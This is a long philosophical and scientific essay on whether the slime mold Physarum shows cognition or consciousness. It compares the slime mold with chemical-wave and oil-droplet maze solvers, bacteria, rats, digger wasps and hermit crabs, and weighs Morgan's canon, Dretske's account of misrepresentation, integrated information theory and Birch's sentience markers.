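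Facts about evolutionary history could still affect how biologists use the word "cognition." Allen notes that some of the molecules bacteria use to sense their surroundings are related to receptors that help neurons store memories. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims point to potassium channels, which carry signals both between neurons and between bacteria living together in a film. If the slime mold's memory turned out to use machinery that shares an evolutionary origin with that of neurons, biologists would have a good reason to study both under one name. The current candidates, absorbed salt and tube widths, do not look much like connections between neurons. A common name could be useful even if the two kinds of memory evolved separately, as "wing" is for bats and insects, but biologists could not assume that findings about one applied to the other, just as they could not infer from a bat's wing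 that a fly's has bones.

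## What would separate cognition from a mechanical process

In 1995, Oliver Steinbock, Ágota Tóth and Kenneth Showalter used a chemical reaction to find the shortest paths through a maze. Tóth also co-wrote the 2000 slime mold paper. Other chemists have since sent oil droplets through mazes, and the droplets are not generally considered cognitive. The sceptics' best argument about the slime mold comes from these systems, though it is easy to infer too much from them.

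### Chemical waves and droplets of oil

Showalter's group used a reaction that makes its own catalyst, so it spreads as a wave. Discover's *Rat vs. Chemist* compares it to a brush fire, which produces the heat that ignites the next patch of brush. The researchers soaked a membrane in the chemicals and cut gaps in it to serve as walls. The maze was about 3 centimetres across, according to Adamatzky's review *Physical maze solvers* (2016). The team touched the membrane with a silver wire to start the wave, and the wave travelled along every open corridor at about 2 millimetres a minute.

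A wave that moves at a constant speed reaches each point first by the shortest route. The team recorded the wave's position every 50 seconds, and a computer used these records to extract the path. *Physical maze solvers* compares the process to a computer procedure that Chin Yang Lee published in 1961. The procedure numbers the squares of a maze outwards from one end, then traces a path back from the other end by always stepping to a lower number. The chemical wave does only the numbering, so something else has to trace the path, which in this experiment was the computer.

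*Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (Lagzi, Soh and colleagues, 2010) describes an oil droplet that moved through a maze. The researchers filled a maze 16 millimetres across with an alkaline solution and put a lump of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit. Within about 40 seconds, the acid had formed a gradient along the corridors. They then placed a droplet of oil containing a weak acid at the entrance. Differences in acidity changed the surface tension around the droplet, and the resulting flow carried it to the acid in about a minute. The walls force the acid to spread along the corridors, so the steepest gradient follows the shortest route, as in Adamatzky's slime mold maze. Neatorama's *humans and rats can traverse a maze and so can a drop* (2010) describes one droplet that took the shortest route and another that went astray twice before reaching the exit.

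In 2003, Michael Fuerstman and colleagues described a closer parallel to the plasmodium, a network of tiny channels. They filled the channels with a thick liquid and pumped in a thinner, coloured one. The coloured liquid stayed out of the dead ends and moved fastest along the shortest route. As it replaced the thick liquid there, that route resisted flow less and so carried more. The coloured path appeared in half a minute. The slime mold's tubes have the same kind of feedback, but they become easier to flow through by widening.

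Lagzi's droplets needed acid at the exit, but those in *Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets* (Mukhopadhyay, Niu and colleagues, 2026) navigated a maze without any attractant. The maze had 17 junctions, each with one branch leading to a dead end and the other towards the exit. The droplets, about 4 millimetres wide, release a polymer and move away from places where it is concentrated. The polymer builds up in dead ends because it cannot escape, so a droplet at a junction tends to turn into the open branch.

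Sixty droplets took a little over five minutes on average to get out of the maze. They took the correct branch on their first attempt at a junction about 80 per cent of the time. If mistakes at different junctions were independent, only about 2 per cent of droplets (0.8¹⁷) would get through all 17 junctions without a wrong turn, so most must have entered dead ends and come back out. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this "automated decision-making", although the droplet only responds to physical forces on its surface. The droplet's behaviour also fits the broad definition of a decision that slime mold researchers use, since a detectable difference between the branches determines which one it takes.

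### Does a physical explanation rule out cognition?

The simplest sceptical argument about the maze has two premises.

Premise 1: The plasmodium ends up on a short path because of how fluid flows through its tubes and how the tubes respond.

Premise 2: Whatever follows from physics needs no cognition.

Conclusion: The plasmodium's success in the maze needs no cognition.

Premise 1 is well supported for the final stage of the experiment, but not for how a plasmodium explores. Premise 2 is too strong, because it would also rule out cognition in brains, which are physical too. A nerve cell fires when charged particles cross its membrane, and in 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predict the shape of the impulse. If premise 2 were true, a complete physics of the rat's brain would show that rats navigate mazes without cognition. But that physics would explain how the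 rat remembers the maze, just as a calculator's circuits explain how it adds.

A sceptic could narrow the premise so that physics excludes cognition only when it explains a result without any state that stores information about the past. Brains could then still be cognitive. The slime mold might be too, because the conductivity of each tube in the flow equations depends on earlier flow. The sceptic could reply that the thin liquid in Fuerstman's channels is also a record of earlier flow. The dispute would then be about what counts as stored information, and a physical explanation of the result would no longer settle it.

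A more modest argument is harder to answer. If things without memory or goals reach the same outcome, the outcome alone is no evidence of cognition. Evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis according to

odds after = odds before × P(short path if cognitive) / P(short path if not).

Suppose someone starts with even odds that the plasmodium is cognitive, and thinks a cognitive cell would find a short path 90 per cent of the time and a non-cognitive cell only 10 per cent. The maze result then raises the odds to 9 to 1. But if the flow equations show that a non-cognitive cell would also succeed 90 per cent of the time, the odds stay even.

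This argument removes one reason to believe the slime mold is cognitive, without giving a reason to believe it isn't. A skier and a snowball can both reach the bottom of a slope, but we can't infer anything about the skier's mind from that. The argument also depends on how closely the outcomes match. Chemical waves don't leave a path behind and droplets don't build a network, so Fuerstman's channels and the flow equations are better comparisons for the plasmodium.

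*Cognition as least action* uses both arguments. It lists water seeping through porous material, chemical waves, droplets and rolling marbles as non-living systems that find efficient paths, and it derives the slime mold's path from the energy that different paths require. Solé and Pla-Mauri conclude that the slime mold's apparent intelligence does not reflect a cognitive faculty. If their reason is that physics explains the result, their argument needs premise 2. But they mention that researchers have applied the same least-action principle to neurobiology, and nobody infers from this that brains lack cognition.

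If their reason is that non-living systems do the same thing, they should conclude only that the maze gives no evidence of a cognitive faculty. The plasmodium could still have one and show it in experiments that the energy account does not cover, such as those on habituation. Proverbio and Giordano, starting from similar physics, consider the slime mold ideal for testing whether problem-solving can emerge from the optimisation of physical dynamics without a nervous system. The two teams largely agree about what the cell does, but they disagree about whether the physics shows how its problem-solving works or shows that the problem-solving is only apparent.

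### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan gave psychologists who study animals a rule for such cases, which was not to explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Morgan had a terrier called Tony that opened the garden gate by lifting the latch with its head, and he had watched it learn to do this. The dog first lifted the latch by accident while looking out through the railings, then did it more and more directly over several weeks. A visitor who hadn't seen the dog learn might have thought it understood latches.

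Under Morgan's canon, the slime mold's behaviour should be explained by taxis rather than comparison, and by the absorption of a chemical rather than learning, unless the lower explanation fails. In the two-armed bandit experiment, taxis towards the next piece of food predicted the plasmodia's movements poorly, so the canon permits a rule based on food they had already found. Morgan later added that the canon does not rule out explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

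The main criticism of the canon is that the lower explanation may be false. Researchers who follow the canon accept the lower of two explanations when the evidence doesn't settle which is right, but they could instead suspend judgement and look for a test. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick made a similar argument in 2008. Wrongly denying an ability is as much a mistake as wrongly granting one. The salt case supports this criticism. Absorption became a convincing explanation because Boussard and colleagues tested it directly, and they would have needed that test whichever explanation was lower.

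It can also be hard to say which explanation is lower. A plasmodium that slows down when a cold spell is due might contain many oscillators with different periods, some of which stay changed for six hours without visible effect. Or it might store one interval and use it to time the slowdown. The oscillator explanation sounds more mechanical, but the stored interval is simpler.

Defenders of the canon can argue that it corrects a known bias toward seeing minds too readily. But people can also be too quick to see a machine, as the best-known story about an apparently clever insect shows.

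### The wasp that repeated itself

The digger wasp *Sphex* stocks its burrow with paralysed crickets for its young to eat. It leaves a cricket at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the usual version of the story, this happened 40 times in a row. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett referred to the story repeatedly over 30 years.

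Behaviour can look intelligent only because nobody has interfered with it. Most plasmodia escape from a U-shaped trap as though they had planned a way round it, but only a third escape when experimenters coat the agar with slime.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the story to its source and finds that the wasps' behavior varied more than the usual telling suggests. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported the 40 repetitions in 1879, but he also described a second colony of the same species in which wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, tested another species, and their wasp broke the pattern after four to seven repetitions. The story reached cognitive scientists through a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source gave both results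 in the same paragraph.

In 1985 Jane Brockmann published a more systematic test of 31 wasps, in which she moved the prey to 15 positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the pattern, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may be useful. Brockmann thought that the wasps re-enter the nest first because prey pulled in backwards without that visit can easily get stuck. A related wasp in the genus *Ammophila* goes from one nest to another, inspects each, and brings food according to what it found there, sometimes a day later.

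Keijzer gives two reasons why the story has survived. One is that it suits both people who think the human mind is unlike anything mechanical and people who think human minds are mechanical too. The other is that an animal stops looking like an agent once an experimenter has complete control over it. Equations that predict what a plasmodium will do may have the same effect on readers, whatever the equations imply about the cell.

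### Stored information

Asking what a cognitive system has that a droplet lacks is more useful than collecting striking performances. One candidate is the use of stored information, but some droplets come close to it. Jin, Krüger and Maaß (2016), in *Chemotaxis and auto-chemotaxis of self-propelling artificial droplet swimmers*, studied oil droplets up to a tenth of a millimetre wide in a solution of surfactant, a soap-like chemical. The droplets move towards fresh surfactant and leave a trail of used surfactant, which repels other droplets. When a channel split around a pillar, the second droplet to arrive tended to take the branch that the first had not taken.

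This tendency fades as the trail spreads out. Half a branch was about 0.2 millimetres long, and the used surfactant diffuses at about 0.0001 square millimetres a second, so the trail should even out in roughly 0.2²/0.0001 = 400 seconds. The tendency did weaken over several minutes.

If the slime mold's trail is memory, the droplet's trail seems to be memory too. One response is to require the information to be inside the system. Baluška and Levin define memory as a stimulus-specific change in internal structure that results from experience and alters later responses. Under this definition, neither trail is memory, but a bacterium's chemical trace of the last few seconds is. The slime mold's tube widths also qualify if they alter its later responses to food, and absorbed salt may qualify too. An ordinary thermostat does not qualify, because events in the room don't change its set temperature.

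### A common scale for unlike goods

An animal that risks danger for food must somehow trade off the two. Biologists often suppose that it puts both on a common scale. Rats with ordinary food in a warm nest will go out into severe cold for tastier food, and plasmodia will enter bright light if the food there is rich enough.

But attraction and repulsion can combine without any valuing. According to *Self-propulsion of chemically-active droplets* (2022), fresh surfactant lowers the surface tension around an oil droplet and used surfactant raises it, so attraction and repulsion both act through surface tension. *E. coli* similarly combines the effects of attractants and repellents in one chemical signal to the motors that drive its swimming. The droplet has no needs that could change how much repulsion a given attraction can overcome. In plasmodia this balance does change with need, since starved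 ones enter light for rich food more readily than well-fed ones.

Experimenters could test whether the plasmodium has a common scale for food, light and cold. Suppose plasmodia accept light when the food there is five times as rich, and accept cold when the food is twice as rich. If the deterrent effects of light and cold belong to one scale and add up, plasmodia should prefer cold food to lit food of the same richness. They should also need food ten times as rich before they accept light and cold together, because adding effects on a logarithmic scale multiplies the ratios. A large departure from ten would suggest that light and cold affect the cell in ways that a single additive scale cannot capture.

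### The possibility of error

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in the 1980s that a state represents something only if it can misrepresent it. A state can misrepresent something only if it has the function of indicating that thing and can fail to do so. Smoke can be a sign of fire, but it doesn't have the function of indicating fire, so smoke from another source is not a misrepresentation.

Dretske's example was a kind of bacterium with tiny magnets inside it. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets align the cell with the earth's field so that it swims down, away from surface water that contains too much oxygen for it. A bar magnet held above the water can make the bacteria swim up instead, which kills them. They seem to have made an error about where the safe water is, but perhaps the magnets' function is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, in which case there was no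 error. Dretske thought a system could avoid this ambiguity by learning new signs of the same thing. If any number of different signs can produce the same internal state, the state is more plausibly about the thing than about any one of the signs.

The slime trail raises the same problem. Plasmodia avoid another cell's slime even on ground they have never visited. This is a mistake if the function of the response is to detect ground they have already searched, but not if its function is to detect slime.

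A plasmodium's slowing when a cold spell is due but does not arrive is a better candidate, since nothing around it at that moment indicates cold. However, the slowing might be only the continued motion of oscillators whose function is not to predict anything. Dretske's solution would require the cell to learn that several different signs mean cold, and nobody has established that the slime mold can learn even one such association.

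The other systems are easier to judge. The droplet that went astray twice was wrong only by the standard of the people watching, because the forces on it determined its path. A thermostat with a candle under it can switch off the heating in a cold house, but tracking the room's temperature is its function only because people gave it that function. Some bacteria swim towards chemicals they cannot use as food, which might be an error of the same disputed kind as in Dretske's example. If a tone has always come before food, a rat that hears it and runs to an empty tray is plainly wrong about the food.

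### Survival and flexible use

Some biologists think goals matter more than representations, especially the goal of survival, which Nakagaki stressed in Times Higher Education. A thermostat serves its owner's comfort, not its own survival. Jin and colleagues' droplets move because they are dissolving, and they dissolve faster in more concentrated surfactant, so moving up the gradient shortens their existence. Bacteria, slime molds and rats act in ways that keep them alive, but so does grass. Serving one's own survival therefore separates living things from droplets and thermostats, but it doesn't settle which living things are cognitive, except for people who already think all of them are.

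Flexible use of what has been learned is a more demanding mark of cognition. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food at the end. When they put food there on the eleventh day, the rats were soon making as few mistakes as rats fed there from the start. The rats had learned the layout while there was no food to find, and used it once there was.

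In tasks involving mazes, railway networks and barriers of light, the slime mold's plasmodium did much the same thing each time, connecting pieces of food with tubes. The different names for these tasks make its behavior look more flexible than it was. To show flexibility, a cell would have to use something it had learned in one situation to do something else.

### Describing the cell as a chooser

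Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. This differs from predicting its behaviour from its physics or design. He applied the idea even to a thermostat, in a very thin sense. The idea works better as a mark of cognition if assuming beliefs and desires must also predict something that a simpler description misses.

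Someone who assumed that one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' droplets wanted to leave the maze would predict its turns correctly about 80 per cent of the time. The physics predicts more, including the timing that a correct turn requires. The droplet must respond before it overshoots into the dead end, so its response time must be no longer than the time the polymer takes to spread to the end of the branch and back. Both times must also be much shorter than the time the droplet would take to drift that far at random. The physics also implies that squirting polymer into the correct branch should turn the droplet towards the dead end, which we would not expect if it wanted to leave.

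Treating the plasmodium as a chooser adds little to the flow equations in the maze, but it was useful in the two-armed bandit experiment. That advantage might disappear if a physical model predicted the same movements. Critics object that cognition would then depend on how much researchers know. Dennett answered that such patterns in behavior are real even if physics could in principle predict every event without them. If plasmodia with very different networks of tubes all follow the same rule for responding to the food they find, separate models of each network would not show what they have in common.

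### Five systems compared

The table applies the six marks to five systems. A question mark means that the score is uncertain.

| Mark | Thermostat | Droplet | Bacterium | Slime mold | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses information stored inside it | No: its setting ignores experience | No: its trail is outside it | Yes: a trace lasts a few seconds | Yes: past cold and light change its behaviour | Yes: it remembers mazes |
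| Trades unlike goods at a rate that depends on need | No: it tracks one quantity | No: forces add up, but it has no needs | ? It combines signals, but need may not matter | ? Hunger matters, but a common scale is untested | Yes: it weighs food against cold |
| Can be in error | Only by its maker's standard | Only by an observer's standard | ? It swims towards useless chemicals | ? It slows for cold that never comes | Yes: it expects food that is not there |
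| Has goals that serve its own survival | No: it serves its owner | No: its movement speeds its end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses one capacity for different tasks | No | No | No: it only steers its swimming | ? The tasks may differ only to people | Yes: it can learn a layout before needing it |
| Is easier to predict as a chooser | No: its setting is enough | No: physics predicts more | ? Simple rules may be enough | ? Yes with two arms, no in the maze | Yes |

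Adding up the scores would be misleading because some marks are much easier to meet than others. The slime mold clearly does better than the droplet on stored information and survival, but a bacterium meets those marks too. The uncertain entries in the table mostly determine whether the slime mold has more in common with the rat than a bacterium does.

One experiment could help with several of them. Researchers could train plasmodia with hourly cold spells across the whole plate, then skip a spell and offer a slightly warmer patch nearby for the first time. If the training only set oscillators going, the plasmodia should move towards the patch more slowly around the time the cold was due, as they did on plain agar. If they moved towards it faster than usual around that time, they would be using the stored interval for a new purpose. They would also be acting on a cold spell that was not coming,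 which would be a stronger case of error than slowing down. An observer who treated them as avoiding the cold would have predicted the faster movement.

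## What would show that a simple organism is conscious

Passing the test with the warm patch would not show that cold feels unpleasant to a plasmodium, or that it feels like anything at all.

### Why cognition does not settle the matter

People process a great deal of information without experiencing it. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) gives the example of holding a cup. The hand's grip changes slightly from moment to moment, but the person doesn't feel the changes. Some human learning is unconscious too. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* cites experiments in which people learned to fear stimuli they had not consciously perceived.

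A rat's spinal cord can learn after researchers have cut its connection to the brain. *Debunking a myth* (Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which the rat's leg hangs over a salt solution. Whenever the leg drifts down, a metal rod at the foot enters the solution and completes a circuit, and the shock makes the leg jerk up. After many rounds, the leg stays up longer. The cord has learned from the consequences of a movement, which is more than anyone has shown in a slime mold. Most researchers assume that an isolated spinal cord feels nothing. If they are right, this kind of learning does not require conscious experience.

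Experience can also continue without any outward sign of cognition. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. The staff presumed she was unconscious and did not explain her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she reported that the treatment had been painful and terrifying, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape it.

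Bainbridge still had a human brain, so her case does not show that experience can exist with very little cognition. But Birch also argues that having experiences does not require the ability to reason or to reflect on them, so a creature might feel pain without being able to think about it. If that is right, a slime mold that failed every test of learning could still feel something.

### Every cell, or everything

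The psychologist Arthur Reber believes that even bacteria are conscious. In *A bull-session with bacteria*, Reber (2019) imagines interviewing two of them. Baluška and Reber (2019) make the serious case in *Sentience and Consciousness in Single Cells*, where they argue that subjective awareness arose with the first living things and is a fundamental property of cellular life. On this view, the slime mold is conscious because it is alive, whether or not it can solve a maze.

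Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) give several arguments for this view in *The CBC theory and its entailments*. In one, they find it inconceivable that a collection of "dumb" genetic mechanisms could give bacteria so many abilities, including navigation and cooperation. But natural selection has had billions of years to produce those abilities one at a time, and it is unclear why their origin would be easier to explain if bacteria had experiences.

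Their second argument is better. Many scientists assume that consciousness requires neurons, but Reber and colleagues say that nobody has identified anything neurons do to create consciousness that other cells cannot do. This is a gap in the opposing view, though it does not show that other cells are conscious.

They also ask how the first conscious animals could have come from ancestors that felt nothing, a problem they call the "emergentist's dilemma". Their own theory has the same problem at an earlier point, since the first living cell came from chemicals that presumably felt nothing. They acknowledge this and suggest that the cell membrane, its internal skeleton and its exchange of molecules with the surroundings together produce sentience, but they do not explain how.

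*Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants* argues that the slime mold is conscious. It treats consciousness as awareness of the outside world, which also requires self-recognition. On this view, the plasmodium is aware because it anticipates repeated events, and it recognises itself because its growing lobes usually stop when they meet. But plasmodia also avoid slime left by other plasmodia, so a lobe could stop because it has met slime, without recognising the slime as its own. And if awareness only means detecting something and responding to it, the slime mold could be aware without having experiences.

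Panpsychists go further than Reber and hold that experience, in some very simple form, is a basic feature of matter, so the slime mold's molecules would have it even if the cell were dead. Most panpsychists do not conclude that every object has a mind of its own, since a heap of stones might contain many tiny experiences without the heap itself experiencing anything. For them, the difficult question is whether the plasmodium's parts combine into a single subject.

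*Vitalism and cognition in a conscious universe* presents *Physarum* as the best-known example of cellular intelligence. That example may help to show that cognition does not need neurons, but it gives little support to panpsychism. If matter has experience regardless of what it can do, an organism's skill at finding food is not evidence that it has experience.

### Objections to conscious cells

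In *Cell consciousness*, Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) object that Reber's group treats "cognition", "intelligence", "sentience" and "consciousness" as near-synonyms. Reber and colleagues do so deliberately, because they think arguments about definitions have held the field back. But blurring these terms makes it too easy to move from evidence that a cell stores information to the conclusion that it feels something.

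Mallatt and colleagues also point out that if every cell is conscious, so is every cell in a human body. Yet brain injuries reduce a person's consciousness, while the loss of other cells does not. Reber answers that the body's cells transferred some of their consciousness to the nervous system when it evolved, but remained conscious themselves. The loss of a skin cell would then end that cell's experience without the person noticing. This answer is consistent with the medical evidence, but it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it.

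Other critics argue that biologists can explain what cells do without mentioning consciousness. Mallatt and colleagues cite experiments on social amoebae and human cancer cells, which found their way through mazes by breaking down an attractive chemical. This lowered its concentration just ahead of them, and they followed the resulting gradient around corners. Woodruff, in *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*, similarly concludes from the genetics of bacterial taxis that sentience does not help explain that behavior.

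Robinson and colleagues make the stronger claim that a few equations describe how bacteria navigate, "leaving no place for consciousness". A physical explanation of a behaviour removes that behaviour as evidence of experience, but it does not rule out experience, just as it does not rule out cognition.

Birch is also unimpressed by the data behind the theory. A 2021 review by Reber and Baluška claimed that single cells can learn to avoid harm, but its only evidence was anecdotal observations from the early 1900s of the pond organism *Stentor*. As evidence of decision-making, the review cited only a magazine article that playfully suggested that bacteria have free will.

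Despite these objections, the more recent paper *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness* again dates the origin of consciousness to the first cells, about 3.8 billion years ago.

### Theories built on brains

Most scientific theories of consciousness began as attempts to explain why some activity in the human brain is conscious and the rest is not. To apply one to the slime mold, we have to ask whether the cell has anything that does the same job as the brain processes in the theory.

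According to global workspace theory, separate systems for perception, memory, evaluation and movement do most of their work unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it wins a competition to enter a central workspace, which broadcasts it to those systems and others. The plasmodium looks a little like this, in that its fluid can carry a signal from food through the whole body and, in a light trap, several patterns of contraction compete before one becomes dominant and the cell leaves.

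Birch stresses, however, that a global workspace is "not just any broadcast mechanism". It needs separate systems to send it information and to use what it broadcasts. In the plasmodium, the same stretch of wall detects the food, softens and moves. The competing contraction patterns are different ways of pumping fluid, and nothing suggests that the dominant pattern makes information about food or light available to separate systems for memory or evaluation. On present evidence, global workspace theory gives no reason to think that the slime mold is conscious.

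Higher-order theories hold that an organism must represent its own mental states to be conscious. Seeing blue, for example, becomes conscious when another state represents the person as seeing blue. A plasmodium that tightens its wall in blue light would need a further state representing that response, and no experiment suggests that it has one. Birch notes that some supporters of higher-order theories link consciousness to a part of the brain found in primates, which raises doubts about whether even other mammals are conscious.

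Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt set a lower standard, but still require a nervous system. They look for two kinds of evidence. The first is learning a completely new action that uses the whole body, as when a rat learns to walk to a lever and press it for food. They take this as a sign of emotional feelings, because the animal is attracted to the reward and later acts on a memory of it. The second is a map of the body and its surroundings built from several senses. They take this as a sign of conscious perception. They find both in vertebrates, arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives.

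Nobody has shown that a slime mold can learn in the first way. The second requirement, as Feinberg and Mallatt mean it, is for something an animal can consult, such as a pattern of brain activity that matches the layout of a scene. A slime mold's body spreads over the ground, and each part responds to the conditions where it lies. This does not meet the requirement, because a stretch of plasmodium in bright light does not represent the light to the rest of the cell.

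All these theories may be biased towards organisms like us. Robinson and colleagues concede that this criticism is partly valid, but argue that we have to start with humans because they are the clearest case of consciousness. A theory that correctly describes how brains produce experience might still miss other ways of producing it.

### What integrated information theory asks

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, has no such bias towards brains. *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* describes it as "blind to synapses, brains and nerves" and uses it to argue that the growing tips of plants are conscious. Tononi starts from features that every experience supposedly has, such as unity and a definite border, and asks what kind of physical system could have them. As *Carving Nature at Its Joints* explains, he requires a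 system that does not break down into causally independent parts.

Imagine two sections of a tube, left and right, each either thickening or thinning. Suppose each section always does next what the other is doing now. Someone who knows the present state of both can predict the next state of both, which is 2 bits of information. Someone who knows only what the left section is doing learns nothing about what it will do next, because that depends on the right one. The same is true of the right section. A simple measure of integration subtracts what the parts reveal separately from what the whole reveals:

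2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits.

If each section instead repeated its own last movement, each would reveal 1 bit about its own future, and the integration would be

2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits.

The current theory uses a more complicated quantity, φ, but a system still scores zero if its parts have no effect on one another.

A plasmodium would almost certainly score above zero, because each tube pushes fluid into others, but according to the theory that would not be enough to make it conscious. *Upper bounds for integrated information* explains that the theory requires a "maximally irreducible" set of units, so the whole cell would have to score higher than any set of units that overlaps with it. If a single fan or a cluster of molecules scored higher, that part might be conscious while the plasmodium as a whole was not.

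It is also unclear whether the units should be tubes, nuclei or molecules, and the result might depend on the choice. Researchers would also have to know how the system behaves from every possible state, including states it never enters on its own. Ray and colleagues measured their tubes at 50 points. If each point is either thickening or thinning, there are 2⁵⁰ possible states, or more than a thousand trillion. Testing one state per second would take about 36 million years. *Beyond mimicry* notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the system, which limits the calculation to fairly small networks.

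Approximations may eventually make a rough estimate possible, but many scientists would not accept the result. Reber and colleagues report that 124 scholars signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, while other experts on consciousness defended it. Reber objects that shaking a beaker of sand makes the grains interact and sort by size, yet nobody thinks the beaker is conscious. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theory would make simple arrays of logic gates conscious, and Tononi accepted that consequence. A high score for a slime mold's network of tubes would not persuade someone who finds that consequence absurd.

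### Looking for markers

Birch's approach does not require choosing one theory. He calls an organism a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help people identify and reduce risks to the organism's welfare. An organism is an "investigation priority" if it falls short of this standard but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and if human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

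Birch counts all adult vertebrates as candidates for sentience, along with octopuses, many crustaceans and adult insects. He classes spiders, snails and nematode worms as investigation priorities. He puts single-celled organisms in neither group because he regards their sentience as speculation without empirical support.

One source of evidence is the eight criteria for pain that a team led by Birch at the London School of Economics drew up for a report to the British government. *The edge of sentience in animals* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2024), a commentary on Birch's book, summarises them. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the slime mold.

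| Criterion | Slime mold |
|---|---|
| Has receptors for harmful stimuli | It detects harmful light and salt, but has no sensory neurons |
| Has a brain region that combines information from the senses | No |
| Sends signals about harm to that region | No |
| Behaves differently when given painkillers | Would be weak evidence, since anaesthetics also affect plants |
| Trades harm off against reward | Yes, it enters bright light if the food is rich enough |
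| Protects an injured part in flexible ways | Not shown |
| Learns new ways to avoid harm, beyond simple conditioning | Not shown |
| Learns to give itself painkillers when injured | Not shown |

The slime mold clearly meets only one of the eight criteria, and even that depends on how strictly we read it. This matters because Birch relies on several markers together. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The facilitation hypothesis* (2020), Birch accepts that an animal might have any one of the learning abilities linked to consciousness without being conscious, but thinks the evidence gets stronger as more of them appear together. Markers add the most evidence when they have separate causes. If softening and tightening of the wall explain both why a plasmodium approaches food and why it sometimes enters the light to reach it, the two behaviours should count as one piece of evidence.

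Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for one ability that would require many others. They borrowed this strategy from research on the origin of life, where scientists disagree about what life is but can agree on a list of features that are enough for it. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list eight features that they think are together enough for consciousness. These include selective attention, a system for evaluating things, and a distinction between self and world. They think unlimited associative learning requires all eight.

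An animal with this ability can learn about a combination of features it has never met before, such as a black and yellow object with a certain buzz and smell. It can connect the object with a sting even if the sting comes after a delay. It can then learn that something else predicts the object, and so build a chain of associations. If the object becomes harmless, or a food becomes dangerous, the animal quickly changes how it responds. Researchers have found parts of this ability in rats, pigeons, goldfish, honey bees and fruit flies, though usually in separate experiments.

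The slime mold is far from meeting this standard, since the evidence that it can learn even one simple association is weak. But Birch and colleagues say that unlimited associative learning is only a positive marker, meaning that it is evidence of consciousness but an organism without it could still be conscious.

Ginsburg and Jablonka's wider theory is less favourable to the slime mold. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, argue that consciousness evolved with unlimited associative learning during the Cambrian period, more than 480 million years ago, and that no organism felt or perceived integrated patterns before then. They count newborn babies as conscious, even though babies cannot yet show this kind of learning, because they already have the brain organisation that evolved for it. A plasmodium lacks both this kind of learning and the brain organisation for it.

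*A litmus test for plant consciousness* calls the slime mold's habituation "a fascinating case", but says it is unclear whether a single cell could have all the kinds of organisation that the paper's proposed test for consciousness requires.

### The hermit crab and the slime mold

The one pain criterion that the slime mold seems to meet has been important in the debate about crustaceans. In 2009 Elwood and Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left when the shell came from a species they preferred. In a related experiment with gradually increasing shocks, crabs in preferred shells tolerated stronger shocks before leaving. *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs* (2016) reports another trade-off, between escaping the shock and avoiding a predator whose odour was in the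 water.

According to the 2016 study, an animal's avoidance of harm is not a mere reflex if it varies with what the animal gives up by avoiding it. A plasmodium also meets this criterion, because whether it enters bright light depends on how much richer the food there is. If this kind of trade-off is evidence that crabs feel pain, it seems inconsistent to ignore it in the slime mold.

Birch has faced a similar problem with the nematode *C. elegans*. The worm will cross a surface that dries it out to reach an attractive smell, but only if hungry enough. Researchers have traced this to a single connection between neurons, through which hunger makes the worm less sensitive to the danger. Birch does not count this as evidence of sentience, because the worm could do this without representing the danger or the food and weighing one against the other. He thinks it plausible, however, that hermit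 crabs represent the value of the shell they would lose.

That difference is less clear than it seems, because a crab inside its shell can presumably feel how well it fits. A second part of Elwood and Appel's experiment is more persuasive. Most of the crabs stayed in their shells at the shock level used. When the researchers later offered them new shells, the shocked crabs were more likely than unshocked ones to move in, approached the new shell faster and spent less time inspecting it, so the shock still affected their behavior after it had ended.

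One way to resolve the inconsistency is to treat a trade-off as weak evidence in any organism. SelfAwarePatterns doubts whether an animal that endures harm to reach food is weighing the two, since the smell of food might produce a stronger impulse than the harm does. The slime mold strengthens this doubt, because the softening and tightening of its wall could be enough to produce the trade-off, although nobody has traced the mechanism as completely as in the worm. On this view, the trade-off that many people found convincing in crabs would count for much less, and the case that crabs are conscious would have to rest mainly on other evidence, including what they did after the shocks.

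Someone could instead say that trade-offs are good evidence of consciousness only in an animal with a suitable nervous system. A high temperature is evidence of infection in a child, but not in a stone lying in the sun, because we know that infection is the usual cause in children. Similarly, we know that humans who put up with pain for a reward usually feel the pain, and that their brains are involved. The comparison with humans has some basis in crabs, because their brains combine information from several senses, but the slime mold has nothing comparable to a brain.

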